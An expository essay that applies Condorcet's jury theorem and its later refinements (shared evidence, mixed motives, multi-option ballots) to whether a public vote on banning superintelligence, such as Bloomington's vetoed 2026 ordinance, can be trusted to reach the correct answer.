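# Voter competence and Condorcet's jury theorem on unprecedented technical questions such as transformative AI

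## What does Condorcet's jury theorem say?

Condorcet's jury theorem is about a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. It relates the chance that the majority picks the correct option to the size of the group and the quality of its members' judgement. If the members judge independently and each is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the result in 1785, and some political theorists now use it to argue that democracies tend to decide well.

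Suppose a country held a referendum on whether the law should permit companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Lawmakers have already taken up this question. Bills in the United States and the United Kingdom would ban superintelligence (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed its own ban on technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" (Sandweiss 2026, *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*). The mayor vetoed it in November 2026, citing worries about enforcement, legal authority, privacy and the local economy (Askins 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). Superintelligence would very probably count as transformative AI, meaning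 AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, so getting the answer right matters a good deal.

Now suppose 54 per cent vote no. Condorcet's theorem helps determine when that result is evidence that no was the right answer. This is a narrower question than whether a majority has the right to bind the people it outvotes.

### Competence and independence

The classical theorem assumes a simple vote between two options. One is the correct alternative, meaning the option that is true or better regardless of what the voters think. The number of voters is odd and nobody abstains, so there can be no tie. Everyone votes sincerely, for the option they believe is correct, and the option with more votes wins.

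A voter's competence, p, is the probability that they choose the correct alternative. A voter who decides by tossing a coin has a p of 0.5. Condorcet's competence condition is that every voter has the same p and that p is greater than 0.5.

Independence means that learning how one voter judged tells nothing about whether another judged correctly, once certain facts are held fixed. In the usual version the fact to hold fixed is which option is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, explain this with an odd sort of coin, one whose shape depends on the truth, so that it leans towards the correct answer. Each voter tosses it once. To an observer who doesn't know the answer, the early tosses carry some information about the later ones, because they hint at which way the coin leans. Once the observer learns the answer, that information is worthless: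 the lean is known, and each toss is a fresh one. (Real voters also share newspapers and theories, which is a reason to hold more than the correct answer fixed.)

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows, and it approaches one as the group grows without limit. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* calls the first conclusion "increasing reliability" and the second "infallibility".

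### The formula, and why numbers help

Call the number of voters n. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), where k runs over every whole number above n/2.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum runs over every k large enough to make a majority. The same formula gives the probability that a biased coin lands heads in a majority of n tosses.

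With three voters at p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly higher than the 0.6 for each voter alone. Larger groups do better still. The table gives the probability of a correct majority, to three decimals, for voters at three levels of competence.

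| Voters | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.515 | 0.485 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| 10,001 | above 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.023 |

If each voter has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, the majority among about a hundred voters is right with a probability of roughly 0.98. At p = 0.51, it takes about ten thousand voters to reach the same probability. For 100,000 voters at p = 0.51, Dietrich and Spiekermann put the probability at about 0.99999999987, and they remark that 100,000 is still small for a modern democracy.

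Condorcet's result follows from the law of large numbers. If each voter is independently right with probability p, the share of voters who are right tends toward p as the number of voters, n, grows. The typical gap between that share and p (its standard deviation) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For 101 voters at p = 0.51, the gap is about five percentage points, much larger than the one point by which p exceeds one half. For 100,000 voters, it is about 0.16 of a point, so the majority would be wrong only if the share fell below p by more than six times the typical gap.

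Adding two voters to an odd-sized group makes its majority more likely to be right when p is above one half. The new voters can change the result only if the original margin was one vote and both join the minority. They then either correct a wrong decision or overturn a right one. A correction is more likely than a reversal by a factor of p/(1 − p), whatever the size of the group. When a group grows from one voter to three at p = 0.6, the probability of a correction is 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 and that of a reversal is 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the rise in the majority's probability of being right, from 0.6 to 0.648.

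### Below one half

If p is below one half, each added pair of voters makes the majority less reliable, because the pair is more likely to turn a correct majority into a wrong one than the reverse. Three voters at p = 0.4 are right with probability 0.352, worse than one of them alone. MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* concludes that the best jury in this case has one member. A group with competence 1 − p is wrong exactly as often as a group of the same size with competence p is right, so 100,000 voters at p = 0.49 pick the wrong option with probability 0.99999999987. If p is exactly one half, adding voters does not change the majority's reliability.

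The size of a majority does not show whether voters tend to be right or wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the size of the split follows the same distribution whether each voter's probability of being right is p or 1 − p. A 54 to 46 result is as likely when voters lean towards the truth as when they lean equally far away from it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust majorities until someone has shown which side of one half p is on, and it is far from obvious what p means for a question nobody has faced before.

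### What a result is worth after the count

The probabilities above belong to a vote that hasn't happened yet. On the morning after the referendum people know the result, and what they want is the chance that this particular majority is right. Condorcet had a formula for that too. If d is the margin, the winner's votes minus the loser's, the chance is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

If fourteen voters, each with p = 0.7, split 8 to 6, six votes on each side cancel and two are left over. Each of those two favours the winning option by odds of 0.7 to 0.3. Together they make the odds (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.845 that the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues, who study panels of AI systems that advise a user, work through this case and compare the result with 0.938, the probability that the same panel's majority is right before anyone has seen the votes. A narrow split is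 therefore a reason to trust the majority less than before the votes were seen.

The formula uses only the vote margin, not the size of the electorate or the winner's percentage. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a jury of twelve that votes 12 to 0 with a jury of a thousand that votes 507 to 493. The thousand are more likely to be right because their margin is larger, 14 against 12, though most people would put more faith in the unanimous twelve. At p = 0.6, the probability of being right is about 0.997 for the thousand and 0.992 for the twelve.

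At p = 0.51, a majority that leads by 115 votes is 99 per cent likely to be right, whether the vote is held in a town or in a country of ten million voters. But ten million independent voters at p = 0.51 should produce a lead of around 200,000. If they produced a lead of only 115, observers should conclude that something was wrong with the assumptions, not that the majority was 99 per cent reliable. The formula treats p as known, but a surprising result is also evidence about p.

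List also identifies two further assumptions in it. One is that both options were equally likely to be correct before the vote. If the winning option had started with only a 10 per cent chance of being correct, the 8 to 6 vote at p = 0.7 would raise that to about 38 per cent, and the majority would still probably be wrong.

The other assumption is that voters recognise the correct answer equally well whichever it is. Suppose each voter has a nine in ten chance of being right if superintelligence should be banned, but only a six in ten chance if it should be permitted, so both figures are above one half. Ten people vote, and six favour a ban while four favour permission. If a ban were correct, about nine of the ten should have voted for it, so four votes for permission would be very unlikely. If permission were correct, about six should have voted for it, and four votes would be only slightly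 fewer than expected. Starting from even odds, the result therefore favours permission by about 10 to 1, even though most people voted for a ban.

The same unequal competence can give voters who all want the correct outcome a reason to vote against their own judgement, a problem David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks raised in 1996. In a group of nine such voters, one who privately judges that a ban is right may reason that her vote matters only if the other eight split 4 to 4. Four yes votes would be very unlikely if a ban were correct, so in that case the odds are more than 20 to 1 for yes, even counting her own judgement, and she should vote yes. If everybody reasons this way, the ballots no longer carry information about what anybody thinks.

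*Jury Theorems* gives two reasons to worry less about strategic voting. In a committee of nine, the reasoning behind it depends on the other eight voting sincerely, so it fails once everyone adopts it. In a large electorate, the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight preference for voting honestly outweighs the incentive to vote strategically. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat strategic voting as a separate difficulty from competence and independence, and suggest that readers who worry about it apply the theorem to people's private judgments instead of their votes. That seems a reasonable way to set the problem aside for a referendum with millions of voters, but the problem matters more in a committee of nine.

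### From Condorcet to theories of democracy

Condorcet stated the theorem in his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. According to the encyclopedia article *Condorcet, Marquis de (1743–1794)*, he wanted to find the conditions under which people have an adequate guarantee that the majority decision of an assembly or tribunal is true. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the first formal proof in 1812. The theorem was then forgotten for well over a century, until the political economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work and wrote about it in 1958. In 1965, Brian Barry became perhaps the first twentieth-century political theorist to insist on its importance. The name "Condorcet Jury Theorem" seems to date from a 1975 article by Bernard Grofman.

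Its appeal to theorists of democracy isn't hard to see. Many arguments for democracy concern fairness: everyone has to live under the laws, so everyone should have an equal say in them. Such arguments leave room for the reply that a few clever people would govern better. The theorem meets that reply on its own ground. At p = 0.6, a majority of 101 unremarkable voters is right more often than a single expert who is right 95 times in 100. (Experts can form majorities too, of course. Eleven of them at p = 0.8 would be right about 99 times in 100, and so would beat the 101.)

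From the 1980s on, writers such as Joshua Cohen developed epistemic democracy, the view that democracy is justified at least partly by its tendency to reach correct decisions. In 1988 Grofman and Scott Feld interpreted Rousseau's "general will", the shared interest he thought citizens discover by voting, as an informal version of Condorcet's argument. Historians and philosophers still dispute that interpretation, and epistemic democrats disagree about how much they can rely on the theorem.

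According to *Jury Theorems*, Black, who revived the theorem, dismissed the idea that an election has any standard of correctness apart from the votes themselves. If he was right, p has no meaning for a ballot on superintelligence, and the formulas don't apply however large the electorate is.

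## Does a vote on transformative AI have a correct answer?

Condorcet's theorem needs a correct alternative that exists before anyone votes, so it doesn't apply if Black's objection holds. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe the underlying dispute as one between epistemic and procedural theories of democracy, each in its pure form. Epistemic democrats think there is a fact about which outcome is best, and they judge a voting rule by how often it finds that outcome. Procedural democrats think there is no such fact, and that an outcome is right because people reached it by a proper procedure. On the procedural view, any outcome of a properly run referendum on superintelligence would be right, but not in Condorcet's sense of matching an answer that was correct before the vote.

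According to *Jury Theorems*, whatever makes an option correct must be independent of who votes, how they discuss the matter and how officials count the ballots. The epistemic view of voting doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer or to believe that moral truths exist apart from human beings. A society's own standards for judging laws are enough, provided they were in place before the vote. Pure matters of taste may not meet the independence condition.

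Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the correct answer doesn't depend on how people vote, and a ballot on AI could violate that assumption. Suppose a country bans superintelligence by 80 to 20, and the margin impresses other governments enough that they follow. If the ban had passed by 51 to 49, they might have ignored it, and the country would only have stopped its own development while others continued. Whether the ban was the better option would then depend partly on the votes. Supporters of Bloomington's ban did hope to spur action elsewhere, as Sandweiss reported. One way to avoid the problem is to hold the margin fixed and ask whether a ban that passed by a single vote would be better than no ban. The answer to that question doesn't depend on the count, although few real voters would think of it in those terms.

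### Facts, values and interests in one ballot question

The question "Should the law prohibit superintelligence until its developers show that it is safe?" is partly factual. A voter would want to know whether people could control such a system, how soon somebody could build it, and what rival companies and countries would do during the ban. Each of these questions has a true answer, so a voter has some probability of getting it right. The theorem can therefore apply to these questions if its other conditions hold.

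A question can have a true answer that nobody is able to find. *Jury Theorems* discusses cases in which all the evidence and other influences on a population leave the truth open. Even an unlimited number of voters can then be wrong, because their votes depend on that evidence. A climate panel or a criminal jury can face the same difficulty, but a ban on superintelligence would add to it. If the ban worked, nobody would build the system or learn whether people could have controlled it, so voters might never find out whether the majority was right.

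Combining several facts into one vote also creates a problem. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, considers whether a group should vote on a conclusion or on its premises when all members agree that the conclusion follows if and only if the premises are true. Suppose everyone agrees that a ban is right if and only if superintelligence would be uncontrollable and rivals would respect the ban. Suppose also that both premises are true, and that each voter has a 0.6 chance of recognising each one, independently of the other. Each voter then has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance of accepting both and voting for the ban. A large electorate voting on the ban itself would almost certainly reject it. If the same people voted on the two premises separately, they would almost certainly get both right, and the ban would follow.

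The single vote does better when the ban is a mistake. If both premises are false, a voter wrongly accepts both with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so 84 per cent of voters can be expected to reject the ban. Combining the facts into one question therefore biases the result against the option that needs all of them to be true, and voters who are usually right about each fact can still be wrong about the policy more often than not.

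How a person should vote on a risk depends partly on their values. Let B be the benefit of superintelligence if things go well, L the loss if they go badly, and q the probability that they go badly. If permitting superintelligence brings either B or L, and banning it brings neither, a ban is better on average when q is greater than B/(B + L). Someone who thinks the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit should therefore support a ban once the risk exceeds 1 per cent, while someone who thinks it would be nine times as large should support one only once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If the evidence supports a risk of 5 per cent, these two people should vote in opposite directions, though neither has made a factual mistake.

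Self-government is another value the safety figures leave out. A voter might believe that a superintelligent system would run the economy safely and well, and still object that people should run it themselves, badly if need be. More evidence of safety won't answer that voter, because safety was never the objection. (The wording of the ballot question is awkward here too, since it promises to lift the ban once developers have shown that the technology is safe.)

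Whether the theorem applies to these disagreements depends on whether one way of weighing risk, benefit and self-government is correct. If one is, voters can be competent or incompetent at recognising it, much as they can with a fact. If not, a majority for caution shows only that most people are cautious. *Jury Theorems* leaves open whether moral facts exist and what they are like, but argues that in politics the more serious problem is often that the question is ambiguous. In a presidential election, for instance, voters may be choosing the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. On the AI ballot, "safe" could mean that the system won't kill anyone or that it won't leave a few companies in charge of everything, and a voter could be right about one and wrong about the other.

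When people vote on their interests, the better option can differ from voter to voter even if they agree on every fact. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose chief concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. The owner of a haulage company might welcome the driverless lorries that could replace him. If each votes for what would be better for himself, both can be right, and there is no single correct option for the majority to find.

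### When the votes measure different things

Epistemic democrats usually deal with interests by assuming that people vote on the common good. Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* argues that at least some ballots are meant to identify which proposal would best promote it. Estlund's dissertation, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), separates what voting means in a theory of democracy from what voters are actually doing. That distinction may help in deciding what citizens owe each other, but it doesn't show that the jury theorem applies, because the theorem depends on what voters were actually judging.

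The philosopher Jonathan Wolff showed in 1994 that the result of a vote can be badly misleading when some people vote for their own interests and others for the common good. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) sets out the example, which works for any two options. Suppose permitting superintelligence is in the interests of 40 per cent of voters and a ban is in the interests of the other 60 per cent. In both groups, 80 per cent believe that a ban would serve the common good. The people who would gain from permission vote for their own interests, and everyone else votes for what they believe is the common good. Permission gets all of the 40 per cent and a fifth of the 60 per cent, for a total of 52 per cent. It wins even though it is against most people's interests and only one voter in five believes it would serve the common good.

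If the ban would serve the common good, 80 per cent of these voters have the right belief, but only 48 per cent vote for it. Condorcet's theorem uses the probability of a correct vote. At 0.48, the majority in a large electorate is almost certainly wrong, whereas at 0.8 it would almost certainly be right. Surveys showing that people hold sensible views about the common good therefore aren't enough to establish competence.

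The example depends on the self-interested voters being on one side. If half of each group voted on interest and half on the common good, the ban would win easily, with 60 per cent of the self-interested votes and 80 per cent of the rest. In a real vote on AI, both sides would include people with a great deal to gain or lose, and some of the distortion might cancel out. Nobody could tell from the total how much had, because a 52 per cent vote for permission could come from Wolff's electorate or from one in which everybody voted on the common good and 52 per cent favoured permission.

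Voting for one's own interests can also be legitimate. Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, reads John Stuart Mill as holding that a vote serves both to communicate a person's interests, so that lawmakers can take account of them, and to advance a view of the common good. That combination makes sense when voters are electing a parliament, because its members can then ask what the voters wanted and why, but a yes-or-no referendum has no such second stage.

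Another reply is to accept that people vote on their interests and to redefine the correct outcome as the one that would win if all voters knew their own interests. The political scientist Nicholas Miller did this in *Information, Electorates, and Democracy* (1986). Competence still has a meaning under this definition because a voter can be mistaken about his interests, for example by supporting a law that will put him out of work.

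Suppose a ban is in the interests of 60 per cent of voters, permission is in the interests of the other 40 per cent, and each voter has a 0.6 chance of voting for what is really in their interest. The ban can expect 0.6 × 0.6 of the vote from people who judge correctly and 0.4 × 0.4 from people who vote for it by mistake, or 0.52 in total. Each voter is ten points better than a coin toss, but the ban's expected share is only two points above half. With millions of independent voters, that is still enough to make the ban almost certain to win.

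This works when the two groups understand their interests about equally well. Suppose instead that people who would gain from permission recognise this with probability 0.9, but people who would gain from a ban recognise it with probability 0.55. The ban's expected share of the vote falls to 37 per cent, and the minority wins by a wide margin. AI could plausibly produce such a split, because an investor in an AI company can see a future gain more clearly than an office worker can see a job loss some years away.

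The majority's interests may also be a poor measure of what is best. Sixty people who would each gain a little can outvote forty who would lose everything. Children, people in other countries and people not yet born also have interests in whether superintelligence exists, but none of them would have a vote. Miller's reply gives the theorem a definite standard of correctness, but a voter who cares about the common good could reasonably regard it as the wrong standard.

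*Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) studies a mixture of common and conflicting interests that seems closer to the AI case. One option is clearly correct in some possible states of the world, while in others voters disagree about which option is better. Nobody knows the true state, but each voter has some private information about it. Odora identifies circumstances in which the probability of a correct majority decision doesn't approach one, however many people vote. With superintelligence, an example of the first kind of state could be that the system would kill everyone. An example of the second could be that people could control it but the gains would go to a few. A voter who expects to be among those few has a reason to discount signs of danger.

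Some people will vote the same way whatever they learn. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) models voters with strong preferences on either side this way, and only those in between vote on their information. Suppose 45 per cent will always support a ban, 35 per cent will always oppose it, and the remaining 20 per cent are each right with probability 0.6. If permission is correct, it gets 35 + 12 = 47 per cent and loses. The voters who use the evidence are competent, but there are too few of them to overcome the ten-point gap between the fixed blocs. Voters in the model partly avoid this problem by calculating how strong a preference should be before it overrides the evidence. The paper describes that calculation as too demanding for most real voters, which seems right.

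### Making two options out of four

The classical theorem also assumes exactly two options, while AI policy offers many. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans in September 2026 what AI companies in the United States should do, and gave them four options. Thirty per cent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said the companies should slow down. The remaining 23 per cent chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

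A campaigner for a ban could truthfully report that 77 per cent want AI companies to stop or slow down, and an opponent that only 30 per cent want them to stop. The ban loses by more than two to one if "stop" is set against everything else, but restraint wins by more than three to one if "stop" and "slow down" are counted together. If the most popular single option wins, the answer is to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise summed up its own poll that month as showing that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

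A yes-or-no referendum on prohibition would have forced the 47 per cent who wanted to slow development to choose a side. If everyone who wanted to stop voted yes and the remaining 23 per cent voted no, the ban would need support from more than about 43 per cent of the slow-down group to pass. The poll can't show whether it would get that support. Another of its questions suggests that the wording would matter a lot. On that question, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Voters could read "No superintelligence until its developers show that it is safe" as a strict version of that popular requirement or as the much less popular halt.

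The information a poll loses depends on the answers it offers. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that, of 2,140 adults surveyed by the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, 64 per cent chose "too fast", 8 per cent chose "too slow" and about a quarter were satisfied with the pace. The 64 per cent could include both people who want a permanent ban and people who would settle for another six months of testing.

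List and Goodin extended the jury theorem to choices among any number of options, exactly one of which is correct. If voters judge independently, and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, then the correct option is more likely than any other to get the most votes. Its probability of doing so approaches one as the electorate grows. This is because, by the law of large numbers, each option's share of the vote settles near the probability that a voter chooses it, and that probability is highest for the correct option.

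Voters can therefore be wrong more often than right. With four options, a 26 per cent chance of choosing correctly is enough if each wrong option is less likely to be chosen. The table gives some of List and Goodin's figures for the probability that the correct option comes first outright.

| Probability of choosing each option (correct one first) | 11 voters | 101 voters | 601 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
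| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.688 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.692 | 0.918 |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.214 | 0.296 | 0.420 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.998 |

The last row shows that merging options can turn an almost certainly correct decision into an almost certainly wrong one. Suppose that stopping is correct, and that voters choose to stop, slow down, carry on or speed up with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If 601 of them choose among all four options, stopping wins with probability 0.998. If the same people instead vote yes or no on stopping, and everyone who preferred another option votes no, the expected yes share is 40 per cent and the chance that yes wins is less than one in a million. The voters are equally knowledgeable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the ballot was written.

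To some extent, that is a good argument for putting more options on the ballot. List and Goodin find that for electorates of more than about 50 voters, choosing the option with the most votes is almost as accurate as the more elaborate rules they examine. But when errors cluster on one option, their condition requires more than voters doing better than guessing. If unsure voters tend to choose the most moderate-sounding answer, a wrong but moderate option can get more votes than the correct one. "Slow down" is a natural choice for someone who is worried about AI but hasn't thought much about what to do, so its 47 per cent may reflect good judgement, its position on the list, or both.

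### Bloomington's vote on a thing that did not exist

Voters deciding on a local data centre can visit an existing one, but Bloomington's council had no superintelligence to examine when it voted on the technology on 4 November 2026. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the ordinance prohibited distributing and deploying the technology. Inside INdiana Business' *Bloomington council approves restrictions on hypothetical artificial superintelligence* (2026) calls the ordinance a preventive public safety measure.

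Dave Rollo, the councilmember who introduced it, said the AI it targeted would outperform people, act autonomously, and improve its own technology without continuous human supervision. Askins reported that Rollo told the council such a system "hasn't yet arrived" but could arrive soon. Members had to judge how dangerous such a system would be, whether a city could keep it out, and whether the definition would cover the AI that local firms and Indiana University already used. They adopted several amendments, partly to narrow the scope and protect ordinary users. Seven of the nine members were present, and all seven voted yes.

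If each of the seven members had a 0.6 chance of being right, they judged independently, and yes and no were equally likely to be correct beforehand, Condorcet's formula gives a 0.94 probability that their unanimous decision was right. But it isn't clear what they would have been right about. A member could vote yes believing that superintelligence would be deadly, that a local ban would reduce the danger, or that a symbolic vote in Bloomington might influence larger governments. The first of these can be true while the other two are false.

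The mayor, Kerry Thomson, who vetoed the ordinance, also acknowledged that AI carries risks, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026). She objected to the ordinance itself, citing problems such as the difficulty of enforcing it and its effect on local research. Rollo answered that the technology was "a deadly risk for everyone" and that the ban wouldn't affect local research. The two could have agreed entirely about the dangers of superintelligence and still disagreed about the ordinance. Overriding the veto required six of the council's nine votes at a meeting scheduled for 2 December, and Rollo hoped to work with the mayor on a version she would sign. Redrafting could settle some of the argument about enforcement, but not whether a superintelligent system would be controllable.

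### Calls for a public decision

Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, want the public involved earlier. They ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Their case rests largely on timing. The companies building the most advanced systems are openly trying to create AGI and expect to succeed within two to five years. If the affected public doesn't shape the agenda now, it may lose the chance.

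Lazar and Pascal expect public involvement to influence the aim while there is still time to change it. A procedural democrat can accept this argument without believing that the question has a correct answer. Someone who hopes the majority will find the truth has more reason to hesitate, because an early vote comes when there is the least evidence about control. Waiting could make voters more competent, but it could also leave them with nothing to decide. A later majority can repeal a mistaken ban on AGI, but it may be unable to undo the damage from mistakenly permitting it. The case for an early ban therefore doesn't require voters to be sure that AGI is dangerous, but it does require them to judge how much they would lose by waiting. That is partly a factual question, and they could all be wrong about it together.

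## Can votes be independent when voters share their sources?

The jury theorem's independence condition fails if voters can all be wrong about AI for the same reason. Condorcet's reasoning assumes that voters make mistakes separately. One voter misreads a report, another misremembers a statistic, and in a large enough electorate the correct votes outnumber the mistaken ones. But if a single false report misleads everyone, adding voters only adds more mistaken votes.

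A secret ballot doesn't prevent shared sources from leading voters to the same error. Secrecy makes votes causally independent, meaning that no vote influences another, but the theorem also requires them to be statistically independent. *Jury Theorems* calls it a tempting mistake to infer the second from secrecy. Two strangers who read the same false story can make the same error without seeing each other's votes.

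That story is a common cause, meaning something that influences several votes at once. Voters share evidence, concepts and theories, and sometimes conditions unrelated to the question, such as noise or heat. These influences usually push votes in the same direction. If one voter gets the answer right, the shared evidence was probably good, so other voters are probably right too. An error makes it more likely that the evidence was bad.

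### Economists before the recession

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the problem with a government that wants to know, in late 2007, whether a recession is coming. The American housing market has started to fall. The government consults a group of economists, prevents them from communicating, and adopts the majority's view. If Condorcet's theorem applied, the government could be almost certain of getting the right answer by consulting enough economists.

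But the economists all read the same public data. If banks' balance sheets look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will fail to predict the recession. They may also interpret the data with the same mistaken theory, for example that the market prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure a lender against default) rarely move together. Dietrich and Spiekermann also describe a case in which the weather gives all the economists headaches and they all forecast badly. In reality, very few economists predicted that the banking crisis would cause a major recession in 2009.

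The problem can be drawn as a causal network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In Condorcet's version, arrows run straight from the state of the world (recession or no recession) to each vote. In the economists' case, one arrow runs from the state of the world to the published evidence, and others run from the evidence to each vote. No arrows connect the votes, because the economists never talk. They still tend to be right or wrong together, because every path from the state of the world to a vote passes through the same evidence.

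The headache weather has arrows to all the votes but none to the recession. A quarrel at home has an arrow to only one vote, so it is a private cause and doesn't undermine independence. A common cause can also affect the state of the world. Suppose people in London guess whether the streets are wet in Windsor by looking at the London sky. The same weather pattern affects both their guesses and the streets.

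Dietrich and Spiekermann revise the independence condition using a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If several things are correlated but don't influence one another, they have common causes, and the correlation disappears once those causes are held fixed. For example, given the data, the theories and the weather, one economist's mistake gives no further information about another's. Holding common causes fixed makes independence much more plausible but competence harder to establish, because each voter must now be more likely right than wrong in those particular circumstances.

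### What misleading evidence does to a large majority

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyzes the case where the common cause is a shared body of evidence. If an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit, Condorcet's assumptions imply that those votes should not change the observer's prediction about the eleventh juror. But a sensible observer would suspect that the evidence in court was misleading and expect another vote to acquit.

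Dietrich and List imagine an ideal interpreter, who doesn't know the truth but draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence. The evidence is misleading if even the ideal interpreter would get the answer wrong, as could happen if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. They assume that each juror is more likely than not to reach the ideal interpreter's conclusion, and that jurors judge independently given the evidence. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal interpreter. Its probability of being right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, and adding more jurors can't raise it above that.

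Let e be the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, and M the probability, from Condorcet's formula, that a majority interprets it correctly. Then the majority is right with probability

eM + (1 − e)(1 − M).

The second term covers the case in which the majority misinterprets misleading evidence and so reaches the truth by accident. The table assumes that each voter has a 0.6 chance of interpreting the evidence correctly.

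| Voters | Evidence never misleading | Evidence misleading one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.703 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.883 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 | 0.900 |

Going from a thousand voters to a hundred million would add almost nothing to the last figure.

The same limit applies to what an observer can infer from the result. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence ban is right, and the voters' shared evidence points to the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever answer is right. A unanimous vote for the ban, however many people voted, could raise that chance to at most 50 per cent. Dietrich and List make the same point about criminal trials, where even a unanimous jury of ten million can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt if the evidence can't.

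Their result also changes how to interpret a large margin. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a larger margin always makes the majority more likely to be right. But when everyone has the same evidence and the electorate is large, a unanimous vote gives almost the same assurance as a vote near the expected split, say 60 to 40, because both show only which answer the evidence favors, not whether the evidence is good.

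A courtroom fits this model unusually well because the law forbids jurors to use outside information, whereas voters can gather their own. In a referendum on hospital funding, millions of voters have sat in different waiting rooms, and their experiences are to some extent separate pieces of evidence. This is closer to Dietrich and List's contrasting case, in which each juror sees the crime scene from a different angle, so each new juror adds information.

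Voters have much less of this private evidence about superintelligence. A nurse may have seen an AI system miss a diagnosis, and a programmer may have watched one do a week's work in an hour, but neither has seen a superintelligent system. To draw conclusions about superintelligence from these experiences, they need a theory of how today's systems relate to later ones, and they probably got that theory from the same few books, interviews and news reports as everyone else.

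### Easy and difficult problems

Dietrich and Spiekermann's New Jury Theorem, published in 2013, covers all common causes of votes, not only shared evidence. They define a "problem" as the correct answer together with every common cause of the votes, including any misleading evidence the voters share. Problem-specific competence is the probability that a voter is right given a particular problem. A problem is easy if this probability is above one half and difficult if it is below.

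One of their examples shows why it isn't enough for voters to be competent on average. Half of all problems are easy, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.99. The other half are difficult, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.49. A single voter is therefore right with probability 0.74. The majority in a very large group gets nearly all the easy problems right and nearly all the difficult ones wrong, so it is right only about half the time. The probability that the majority is right is about 0.71 with 101 voters and about 0.51 with 10,001, both lower than for a single voter.

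The New Jury Theorem has two premises. The first, New Independence, is that for any fixed problem, voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The second, New Competence, is that all voters have the same problem-specific competence and that it tends to exceed one half, in the sense that a competence of 0.51 is at least as common as 0.49, 0.6 is at least as common as 0.4, and so on. The example above violates New Competence because voters have a competence of 0.49 on half of all problems and never one of 0.51.

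Under these premises, a larger group is at least as reliable as a smaller one, averaged over the problems it might face. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the share of easy problems plus half the share of borderline ones, on which each voter is as likely to be right as wrong. If 80 per cent of problems are easy and 20 per cent are difficult, the limit is 0.8. The limit is one, as in Condorcet's theorem, only if every problem is easy.

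Dietrich and Spiekermann also give a more varied distribution, in which voters have a competence of 1 on 10 per cent of problems, 0.8 on 20 per cent, 0.6 on 35 per cent, 0.4 on 20 per cent, 0.2 on 10 per cent and 0 on 5 per cent. The easy problems, those on which competence exceeds 0.5, make up 65 per cent of the total, so the majority in a very large group is right about 65 per cent of the time. A single voter is right 57 per cent of the time, so adding millions of voters improves accuracy by only eight percentage points.

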